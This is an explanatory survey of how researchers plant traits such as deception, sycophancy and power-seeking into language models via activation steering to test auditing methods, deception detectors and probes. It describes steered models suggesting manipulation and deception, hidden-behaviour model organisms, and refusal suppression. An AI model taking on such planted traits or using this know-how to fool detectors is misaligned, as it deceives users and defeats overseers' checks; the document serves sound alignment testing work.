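# Planting traits by activation steering to build alignment testbeds with known ground truth

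## What is a testbed with a planted trait, and why use steering to plant it?

A testbed with a planted trait is a language model, or a set of them, that an experimenter has deliberately given a disposition such as flattery, dishonesty or power-seeking. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the goals people intend, build these testbeds to test methods for finding out what a model values or is inclined to do. The experimenter records which trait was planted and scores each method's findings against that record. One way to plant a trait is activation steering, which shifts the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to the numbers the model computes as it runs. The experimenter can then define the trait as that list, which makes the record unusually exact.

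### Why an ordinary model cannot serve as the test

If an auditor runs a new method on a commercial chatbot and concludes that the model leans towards seeking power, nobody can check whether the conclusion is right. The model's dispositions came from training on text and feedback rather than from values its developers wrote in directly. Asking the model does not settle the matter either, because conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

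Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the examples needed to score a deception detector, which are ones that somebody can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In one of their cases, a system prompt tells Gemini, Google's model, that it is Qwen, another company's model. When Gemini then introduces itself as Qwen, a naive labeller records a lie. But the researchers found it very difficult to talk the model out of the claim, and they think the prompt had changed what it believed. Whether the claim is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the model believes, which the labeller has not established.

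Methods that look inside the model face the same shortage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain models through their internal computations, reports that widely accepted benchmarks are still lacking and leaves open whether such explanations have an objective ground truth. One remedy it proposes is to build toy models with known mechanisms.

Planting extends that remedy to larger models, and statisticians have long used a version of it. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares methods for auditing the answers of language models, takes real answers, keeps their structure, and shifts those in a few chosen groups by a known amount. The experimenter can then count how many of the planted effects a method found and how many of its alarms were right. If nothing is planted, every alarm is false.

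A planted signal also makes a negative result informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a certain irregularity was absent from a model, but a broken estimator would also have found nothing. The paper therefore first tested the estimator on a planted direction along which the loss grew as the fourth power, and required it to return a value above 3. It returned 4.00. On a planted ordinary direction, where the right answer was about 2, it returned 2.00. The paper treated the estimator's reading of 2 everywhere else as evidence that the irregularity was absent only after these checks.

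### Instructing, training, steering

An experimenter can plant a trait in a model in three ways, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by what they change. Prompting changes the model's input, fine-tuning changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and steering changes the intermediate results it computes as it runs.

The easiest way to plant a trait is to instruct the model, for example by writing "you are a shameless flatterer" in the system prompt. But the prompt then contains the answer, and a method being tested can succeed by reading it there. For this reason, *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, trains its rules into the weights. Instruction also makes the label less certain, because the model may only be playing a role. Smith and his co-authors compare a model that plays a deceptive character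 to an actor, who says false things without trying to fool the audience.

Training can produce a model organism, which is a model given an unwanted or odd behaviour on purpose so that others can study it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours. The experimenter knows the training data and can measure the resulting behaviour, but has to infer what training changed inside the model. A model trained to call the sky green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have picked up a reflex with no belief behind it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were nominally lying about. The internal traces of a behaviour also vary. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how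 well interpretability methods work on an organism depends strongly on how its makers trained it.

Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. To see what it does change, a reader needs a rough picture of the machinery.

### How steering works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. The numbers in a token's vector at a given layer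 are that token's activations. GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,600 of them per token at each layer, and large models have tens of thousands.

Every layer changes the model's activations by adding to them, so an experimenter can do the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model continued other texts. After "I hate you because", the unaltered model produced an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The method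 needs no training, and one pair of prompts can be enough.

Steering works to the extent that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and his co-authors rely only on a weak form of it, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects.

Persona vectors apply the technique to character. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a compact account. The experimenter starts with a trait's name and a short description. A strong language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, one member of each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the experimenter records its residual stream at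 a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

v = (mean activation of answers that show the trait) − (mean activation of answers that suppress it)

Whatever the two groups share, such as the topic of the questions, should largely cancel in the subtraction. To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h at that layer, for every token the model generates, by

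h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Lambert describes a model steered towards "evil": at α = 0.5 its advice is slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

The same vector can also be used to read the trait from the model's activations. Projecting an activation onto v measures how far the activation extends in v's direction. Lambert reports that this projection, taken at the last token of the prompt, predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait.

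A probe also reads activations, but its direction comes from fitting a classifier to labelled examples. In the simplest case, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes out, the probe computes a score

z(h) = w·h + b

by multiplying each activation by a fitted weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A score above zero means that the probe classes the token as having the property. Probing began as a way to find out what information a simple classifier could extract from a model's layers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces its later turn into a safety monitor. Researchers have since fitted probes for honesty, power-seeking and hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour, among other properties that *Undercurrent* (2026) lists.

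To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten persona vectors, one for each pole of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The vectors for outgoing and solitary had a similarity of −0.843, close to opposite. Those for nervous and careless had a positive similarity, although the traits belong to different dimensions, so confusing the two would be an understandable mistake.

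### The case for steering

The main reason to plant a trait by steering is that the experimenter knows the vector's direction and length, and the layer and tokens where it was added. Lindsey's study of introspection depends on this. Lindsey made an "all caps" vector by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters, injected it into Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Lindsey could then check the model's answer against the concept that was injected. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials at a suitable layer and strength.

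The dose is adjustable as well. An experimenter can lower α in small steps and record the point at which an instrument stops finding the trait, which gives a sensitivity curve where a single trained model gives one pass or fail. Feng and his co-authors had another language model score the steered answers for how strongly they expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. Four of their ten vectors gave these results:

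| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering can turn the first two traits up or down gradually. The model was already so dependable that steering could add little. Self-interest barely responded, which Feng et al. attribute to safety training. This is a problem for testbeds because selfishness is the sort of value an auditor would most want to plant. However, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found power-seeking and sycophancy among the most steerable of 50 behaviours, so the resistance may be specific to self-interest or to the models involved.

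Increasing the steering strength strengthens the trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and saw trait expression rise, peak at low to moderate values and then fall, while the coherence of the text dropped towards zero. Their strengths can't be compared directly with Feng's, because α multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the texts used to compute it, so each testbed needs its own search for a usable range.

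Setting α = 0 gives h′ = h, which restores the original model as an exact control, with the same weights and prompts. Any systematic difference between an instrument's readings with the vector on and off therefore comes from the vector and its downstream effects. Fine-tuning is hard to undo, as Ostermann et al. note, and choosing a control for a fine-tuned model organism is less straightforward. *The Model Organism Lottery* considers both an ancestor of the model and a sibling.

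Testbeds should also be easy to make in large numbers, because a method that succeeds on three models may have been lucky. *AuditBench* trained each hidden behaviour into a model using 6,000 chat transcripts or 40,000 documents. Bas and Novak built 50 vectors from 200 examples each and used them all at a single layer of one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Vectors can also be mixed. Lambert reports that adding the inventive and outgoing vectors together raised the model's extraversion score by 1.13 and its openness score by only 0.20. The small rise in openness suggests that an experimenter may know exactly which vectors were added but only roughly what character they produce.

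Steering works much better for some targets than others. On personality traits, Bas and Novak's steered model scored 90.8 for trait expression, compared with 87.9 when the same model was instructed to show the trait. On public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with instruction. They argue that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge an impersonation needs. That limit is tolerable for testbeds about values. Steering also cut the average relevance of the answers from around 80 under instruction to 44.0, which is a more serious problem because an instrument might identify the steered model by its irrelevant answers.

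### Two doubts

The first doubt is that such an exact answer key may make the test circular. Adding αv to an activation changes a linear probe's score at that layer by exactly α(w·v), where w is the probe's direction. If w came from the same kind of contrasting texts as v, the two are likely to point in similar directions, and the score will rise by arithmetic, whatever the model does next. Success would then show little more than that two methods of finding a direction agree.

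The second doubt is that a steered trait may be unlike a trained one. The dispositions that worry auditors come from training, and Lindsey cautions that injection puts a model in a setting unlike those it meets in training or deployment. Lambert reports that fine-tuning outperforms steering for giving models a character. Cooney and his co-authors provide direct evidence that a detector's accuracy can depend on how a trait gets into a model. They tested lie detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on models they had trained to lie. For the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on the instructed models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They did not test steered models, but a detector validated only on steered models could have a similar drop in accuracy on trained ones.

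## How is a steered testbed built and checked?

Both doubts depend on how the experimenter makes and places the vector. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an experimenter wants to make a copy of a chat model risk-averse with money. When users offer the original model a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $120, it takes the certain payment 30% of the time, although the gamble is worth $60 on average. The experimenter wants to raise that rate substantially with a single vector while changing little else.

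### Choosing and defining the trait

The experimenter first defines the trait as behaviour that can be counted, such as "takes a guaranteed payment over a gamble that is worth more on average". "Risk-averse" would be too vague, because one reader might look for hedged wording and another for refusals to give medical advice.

Many traits can't be counted so easily and need a judge with a rubric. For *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for 67 behaviours and had a language model score answers against them. Each rubric has a one-sentence definition, and most also have four rating levels illustrated by examples. One of the researchers then rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores. The researcher's and the model's rankings agreed closely enough to meet the team's own standard for only four of the 15. An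 answer key based on a judge model's scores has the same uncertainty.

The trait also has to be one that steering can plant. The 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak tested fall into five groups and are a useful guide. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They computed the vectors at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Four of the groups scored as follows, with the same model under instruction as the baseline:

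| Group | Steered | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The misalignment group is the most relevant to auditors because it includes deception, manipulation and sycophancy. Its average score was 71.3, but results varied widely between traits. Hallucination scored more than 60 points higher with steering than with instruction, while psychopathy scored lower. Answers were also less coherent with steering, averaging 49.3 compared with about 88 under instruction. The coherence average covers all trials and may include steering strengths well beyond the useful range, but it shows that a high trait score alone does not make a testbed usable.

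Ong and his co-authors counted a behaviour as steerable only if its vector significantly moved the behaviour's own score in the intended direction on at least one set of prompts, and never significantly moved it in the opposite direction on another. Of the 67 behaviours, 52 passed on two Gemma models and 47 passed on Qwen2.5-7B. A tendency to verify information passed on two of the three models, but the researchers found no usable strength for it on the third. An experimenter therefore has to test steerability again on each new model.

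### Writing the contrast set

For the risk-averse model, the experimenter writes five system prompts that urge caution with money and five that urge boldness, and combines each with 20 questions about money. The two sets should differ only in that trait. For example, if the cautious answers usually pick option A, the vector will contain a preference for the letter A. The experimenter therefore swaps the order of the options in half the questions.

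The negative side can show the opposite trait or merely lack the trait. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) calls the first design contrastive and the second random. In the invented case, a contrastive vector runs from boldness to caution, and a random one from ordinary talk to caution.

Some contrast sets give much more reliable vectors than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between the size of the gap between the two groups and the success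 of steering. Both results can hold, because how much the groups overlap depends on how widely each is spread as well as on the gap between them. Computing the vector from more examples also helped, as it let Bas and Novak steer harder before the text became incoherent.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a trait has no single correct vector. The experimenter should therefore save the contrast set with the vector it produced.

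### Computing the vector and placing it

The experimenter computes v by subtracting the average activation on the bold side from the average on the cautious side. Each layer gives a different v, so the experimenter has to search for a suitable layer. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026), a benchmark of steering methods first released as SteeringControl, tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth. Ong et al. chose layers near the middle of their three models (16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28). A vector added near the end would leave few layers to act on it.

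The experimenter also chooses which tokens receive the vector. Ong's team steered every token of the prompt and the answer, while the persona-vector recipe steers only generated tokens. One method in *SteeringSafety* steers only the tokens after the user's instruction. Siu and his co-authors suggest that placing the vector this narrowly may cause fewer side effects but produce a weaker trait, though they did not test this separately. For a testbed, steering every token has the practical advantage that the experimenter can store the vector in the model itself.

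### Storing the trait in the model file

During development, experimenters usually add the vector with a forward hook, a short function that intercepts a layer's output each time the model runs. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hooks on three layers that add a vector at every step of generation. Hooks are awkward in a finished testbed because everyone who uses the model has to run the extra code, and anyone who reads that code can find the vector.

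A bias term does the same job without extra code. In many transformers, the last operation in a layer multiplies a vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed list of numbers b called the bias, and adds the result to the residual stream. If r is the stream just before this operation, the layer's output is

h = r + Wz + b

Steering adds αv to that output:

h′ = r + Wz + b + αv = r + Wz + (b + αv)

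Replacing b with b + αv therefore gives the same h′ as a hook would for every input, apart from rounding. If the architecture has no bias there, the experimenter adds one equal to αv.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this identity to make a more truthful model. It steered selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. These additions sum to one constant vector per layer, so the team could write that vector into the layer's bias and release an edited Llama 2 7B that runs without separate steering code. Biases can also change behaviour a great deal. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one added vector per layer and froze all the original weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then solved 87.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 66.0%, the same as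 when all the weights were trained.

Steering is equivalent to a bias only if it adds the same vector at every token of every input. A bias acts on the prompt as well as the answer, so an experimenter who tuned the vector on generated tokens alone has to retune it before storing it. Methods that steer only on certain prompts, or that remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one, can't be stored as a bias. Some architectures rescale a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, in which case the bias has to be added after the rescaling.

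### Setting the strength

Activations, like steering vectors, differ in length between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses α as a fraction of each activation's length. This makes settings comparable, but the addition then differs from token to token, so it can no longer be written as a fixed bias. Ong and his colleagues scale by a fixed number for each layer, which keeps the addition constant across tokens. Even in these units, the upper end of the widest usable range for a behaviour fell between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

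Taimeskhanov and his co-authors explain mathematically why too much steering ruins the text. In the simplified model they analyse, each candidate next token z has a score that changes in proportion to α:

score of z = (score without steering) + α·m

where m measures how strongly v favours that token. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. As α grows, most tokens become more likely for a while and then less likely, as tokens with a larger m overtake them. At very high α, the few tokens with the largest m take nearly all the probability, and the model repeats them whatever the sentence needs. Between these extremes is a useful range, because tokens related to the trait are still gaining probability after unrelated ones have begun to lose it. The researchers checked their predictions on eleven language models.

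In full-size transformers, making αv much longer than h also leaves the later layers with very little information about what the user asked. These layers rescale each activation to a standard length before processing it, so the rescaled sum of h and αv points almost exactly along v for every prompt.

Coherence can fall sharply as steering gets stronger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and collected answers to 313 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. All 313 answers were coherent at α = 1, but only one was also harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at α = 3, and four at α = 5. A low count of harmful answers could therefore mean that the steering was too weak or that it had made the text incoherent, so an experimenter has to record coherence at every strength.

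Researchers use several rules to keep steering from becoming too strong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried strengths in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest at which the model's incoherence score stayed at or below 10%. Ong's team required every sampled text to avoid heavy repetition and to be at most 20% more surprising to the unsteered model than normal. Siu et al. rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This last rule suits traits that should appear only in special situations, but it could reject the settings that work best for a trait such as pessimism, which should affect ordinary answers too.

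In the invented case, v has length ‖v‖ = 8, and the experimenter chooses α = 1 because higher values garble some answers. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along every direction. Adding v then moves every activation 8 units, or four standard deviations, along v's direction. If the model has 4,096 numbers per token, an activation typically lies 2 × √4096 = 128 units from the average, so the change is only about 6% of that distance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a similar measure, the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. Many of its effective settings changed activations only modestly, and larger changes more often led to unstable or degenerate text.

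### Checking the trait and the text

The experimenter measures the trait on new prompts that were not used to compute v or choose α. Li et al. did this by cross-validation. They found directions on one half of their questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. In the invented case, the steered model takes the certain payment in 80% of 500 new choices, compared with 30% for the original model. The standard error of the difference is less than three percentage points.

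An average can hide prompts on which the vector has no effect or the opposite effect, a common problem in the studies Braun reviews. The experimenter should also report how many prompts moved the wrong way, and should test other formats, such as open questions about what to do with savings. If the model avoids gambles only in multiple-choice questions, the label "risk-averse" is too broad.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a judge model to rate the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, with the instruction that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. Without that instruction, a judge might lower an answer's score for showing the planted trait. The coherence ratings fell as steering towards altruism grew stronger.

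Careful steering tends to preserve general ability. Across the settings Siu and colleagues report, average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2%. Li and colleagues' truthfulness vector even raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 35.7% to 40.2%. These tests can reveal that a model is badly damaged, but a model can pass them and still have several traits the experimenter did not intend.

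The remaining check replaces v with random vectors of equal length, added at the same layer and tokens. If random vectors also made the model cautious, the effect would come from disturbing the activations, not from the chosen direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a random direction at its best strength raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the difference-of-means vector raised it to 42.3%. In a small test with a single random seed, Ong's team found that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. *CBMAS* (2026) adds a second control, a vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Random vectors are a weak control for finer claims about what v represents, but they take little compute to test, and experimenters should run several.

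### Measuring spill-over into other traits

Steering usually changes more than the intended trait. Ong and his co-authors measured these side effects by steering each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts and scoring every answer for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, far larger than random directions produced.

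One pattern, in which many vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A model's wordiness could therefore reveal that it had been steered, just as irrelevant answers could. In the invented case, the experimenter would compare answer lengths with and without v and count how often the model adds unrequested warnings.

Comparing vectors cannot replace these measurements, because cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the side effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show that steering one trait often affects a second trait differently from how steering the second affects the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among trait pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects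 with opposite signs.

*SteeringSafety* measures the side effects of steering on safety. Siu and his colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Removing the KL limit made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled the side effects.

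These results do not all carry over to testbeds. The two methods that suppressed refusals best remove or reset a direction rather than add a constant vector. On refusal, their ratios of intended effect to side effects ranged from 4.6 to 9.7, while no additive method exceeded 0.9. A model that rarely refuses may therefore be hard to build for a testbed with an added vector alone. Side effects also matter for scoring. If a vector for risk aversion also makes the model more sycophantic, a method that correctly reports sycophancy would be marked wrong under an answer key that lists only risk aversion.

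### Writing and hiding the answer key

The answer key should record both what the experimenter added and what the checks found. For the invented model, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Trait | Takes a certain payment over a gamble worth more on average |
| Contrast set | 5 cautious and 5 bold prompts, each with 20 questions |
| Vector | All 4,096 numbers of v; ‖v‖ = 8 |
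| Placement and strength | Layer 15, every token; α = 1 |
| Safe choices on new prompts | 30% without v, 80% with v |
| Safe choices with 20 random vectors | 27–33% |
| Coherent answers | 99% without v, 97% with v |
| Knowledge test | 68% without v, 67% with v |
| Unrequested warnings | 10% without v, 18% with v |

The experimenter then hides the key from the people who test the method. The testers receive steered copies, unsteered copies and copies with random vectors, all under neutral names, and do not see the contrast set or the list of traits. Before testing begins, the experimenter also decides which findings will count as correct, for example whether "cautious" is close enough to "risk-averse". *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of how reliable steering is, shows how to document such precautions. Its archive contains preregistered plans, fixed pass marks, locked data and checks on who had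 access to which data.

Storing the trait as a bias makes the key harder to hide. Anyone with the edited file and the public original can recover αv exactly by subtracting one from the other. If the original has no bias at that place, the added one is conspicuous even without a comparison. The experimenter can keep the files on a server and let testers request only answers and activations. If the method being tested needs the weights, the copies with random vectors at least prevent testers from treating every added bias as a planted trait.

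## What does the experimenter know once the vector is in place?

The answer key for the invented model covers a vector, a change in behaviour and a trait. Each of these can pass for the testbed's ground truth, but the experimenter knows them in different ways:

| "Ground truth" as | In the invented model | How the experimenter knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector | v, added at layer 15 with α = 1 | Exactly, from having added it |
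| The behaviour | 80% safe choices instead of 30% | By measurement, on the prompts tried |
| The value | "The model is risk-averse" | By interpreting the behaviour |

A method can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. For example, an auditor who reports an unusual shift at layer 15 has found the vector but has not yet learned anything about the model's goals.

### From the vector to the behaviour

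The effect of v on the model's answers depends on how the later layers respond to it, so the experimenter has to run the model to find out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes vectors for dozens of concepts, each built from 64 pairs of passages. The researchers dropped the one for xylophones because it did not make the model talk about them. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that correctly separate texts showing a concept from texts without it, but suppress the concept when added.

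Reversing the sign of a vector does not reliably reverse the behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a model played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector. Subtracting a small amount of the vector made the model slightly more self-interested, but subtracting a large amount increased its offers. At high strengths, the model's stated reasons sometimes did not match its choices, so an answer key that records only the reasons or only the choices is incomplete.

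The measured behaviour can also depend on the type of test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. A refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in free answers. A sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made free answers more sycophantic. An experimenter who used only multiple-choice questions would have recorded the wrong effect for both vectors.

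### What would make it a value

People who value financial security care about it consistently, at work and at home. They will trade some income for it, but not an unlimited amount, and it guides them in choices they have never faced before. It is reasonable to require at least these three behaviours of a model before saying that it holds a value.

A stored steering vector is the same for every token of every prompt, so the vector itself holds no information about which option is risky, how much money is at stake, or whether the conversation concerns money. Any sensitivity to those facts has to come from later layers, which combine the vector with what the model has computed from the prompt. The experimenter therefore has to test whether the resulting effect behaves like a value.

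In the invented case, the experimenter could vary the payoffs. A risk-averse model should take a certain $50 over a 50% chance of $120, but switch to the gamble once the possible prize is large enough. If the steered model also takes a certain $1 over a 50% chance of $1,000, an attraction to the word "certain" explains its choices better than risk aversion does.

Steering can shift trade-offs between real values. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores measured how far the answer favored one value over the other. For each of eight conflicts, they built a direction using only labels from other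 conflicts, and steered Qwen2.5-7B both ways along it. The difference moved in the intended direction in all eight, by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. But the effect on honesty against wellbeing was small, and some individual random directions caused large changes.

This result supports steered testbeds only in part, because Che and Wu did not add a constant. With u as a direction of length 1, they replaced each activation h by

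h′ = h + (α − u·h)u

which sets the activation's component along u to α, whatever it was before. A bias cannot do this. The operation also overwrites anything the model had computed along u about the particular request.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to finding how a model represents its own preferences. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and fitted a probe to predict this from activations. They then added the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. As they went from steering strongly against a task to steering strongly for it, the model's chance of choosing that task rose from about 1% to 99%. But the researchers had to decide which task to steer towards, and a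 bias cannot mark one option as better because it adds the same vector to both.

Testing whether the value guides new choices is harder, because the experimenter needs some expectation of what else a holder of the value would do. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) based their expectations on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone), tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The researchers placed 20 values 18 degrees apart, so the expected similarity of two vectors k steps apart is cos(18° × k). They then compared this with the similarity of real steering vectors in Qwen3.5-9B.

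Vectors computed as differences of average activations partly reproduced the circle, with a rank correlation of 0.46 in the base model. Vectors trained to make the model choose the desired answers had correlations of at most 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero, although both kinds steered the target value about equally well. Steering towards one value with average-difference vectors also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while the trained vectors shifted the other values much less predictably.

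So two testbeds can score the same on "benevolence" and differ in everything else one would expect of a benevolent model. This moderately favours the average-difference recipe for planting values. The support is not stronger because the correlation fell to 0.24 in the chat-tuned version of the model, the kind most testbeds use, and because Schwartz's circle describes people, while a model could have stable values organised differently.

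### What the label leaves out

The vector contains every difference in the contrast set, not just the one the experimenter meant to put there and named the vector after.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, demonstrate this with two moral theories. Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. To get a vector for each theory, they subtracted a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply the theory. They then steered three models on new dilemmas and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory. Instructing the models separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. Steering with either vector moved both scores together, and the difference stayed below one twelfth of a point. Sometimes the two vectors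 produced the same answer word for word.

The vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what the Kantian and utilitarian vectors share and d is what separates them. The separating part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The rest resembled a request to apply some ethical framework, without saying which. An experimenter who planted the Kantian vector and wrote "Kantian" in the key would have planted mostly a tendency to moralise. The same recipe did separate an optimistic from a pessimistic tone, so the problem depends on how much the target shares with its neighbours.

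Controls with random vectors cannot detect this error, because a random vector does not represent a neighbouring trait. Xu and Sun address it by building a second vector for a competing target in the same way and scoring both traits under both vectors. The invented model's contrast set partly prevents the error, because it compares caution with boldness and anything the two share cancels out. But a cautious prompt may also be gloomier than a bold one, so the experimenter should build a vector for pessimism and check whether it raises safe choices as much as v does, and whether v makes the model more pessimistic about the weather.

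*SteerCheck* includes a case in which steering seems to have planted a neighbouring trait instead of the intended one. It steered two models against sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. It scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons for each kind of user. Steering improved the scores in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered them in three of the four when the user was right. This pattern fits a tendency to contradict the user better than it fits a commitment to the truth.

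A steering vector can also encode the answer format. Gao and his co-authors designed Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation to detect this. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping each vector fixed. If a vector meant to favour "expected" encodes the meaning, it should steer the model towards whichever letter now stands for "expected", but if it encodes the letter, it should still steer towards C.

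Averaged over four models, the effect of steering mostly depended on the letters rather than their meanings. Under the original assignment, where letter and meaning coincide, steering raised the target's score relative to its alternative by 4.63 log-likelihood units. When A came to mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the old letters gained 3.00, while the intended meanings lost 0.33. The old letters gained more than the meanings under all five reassignments.

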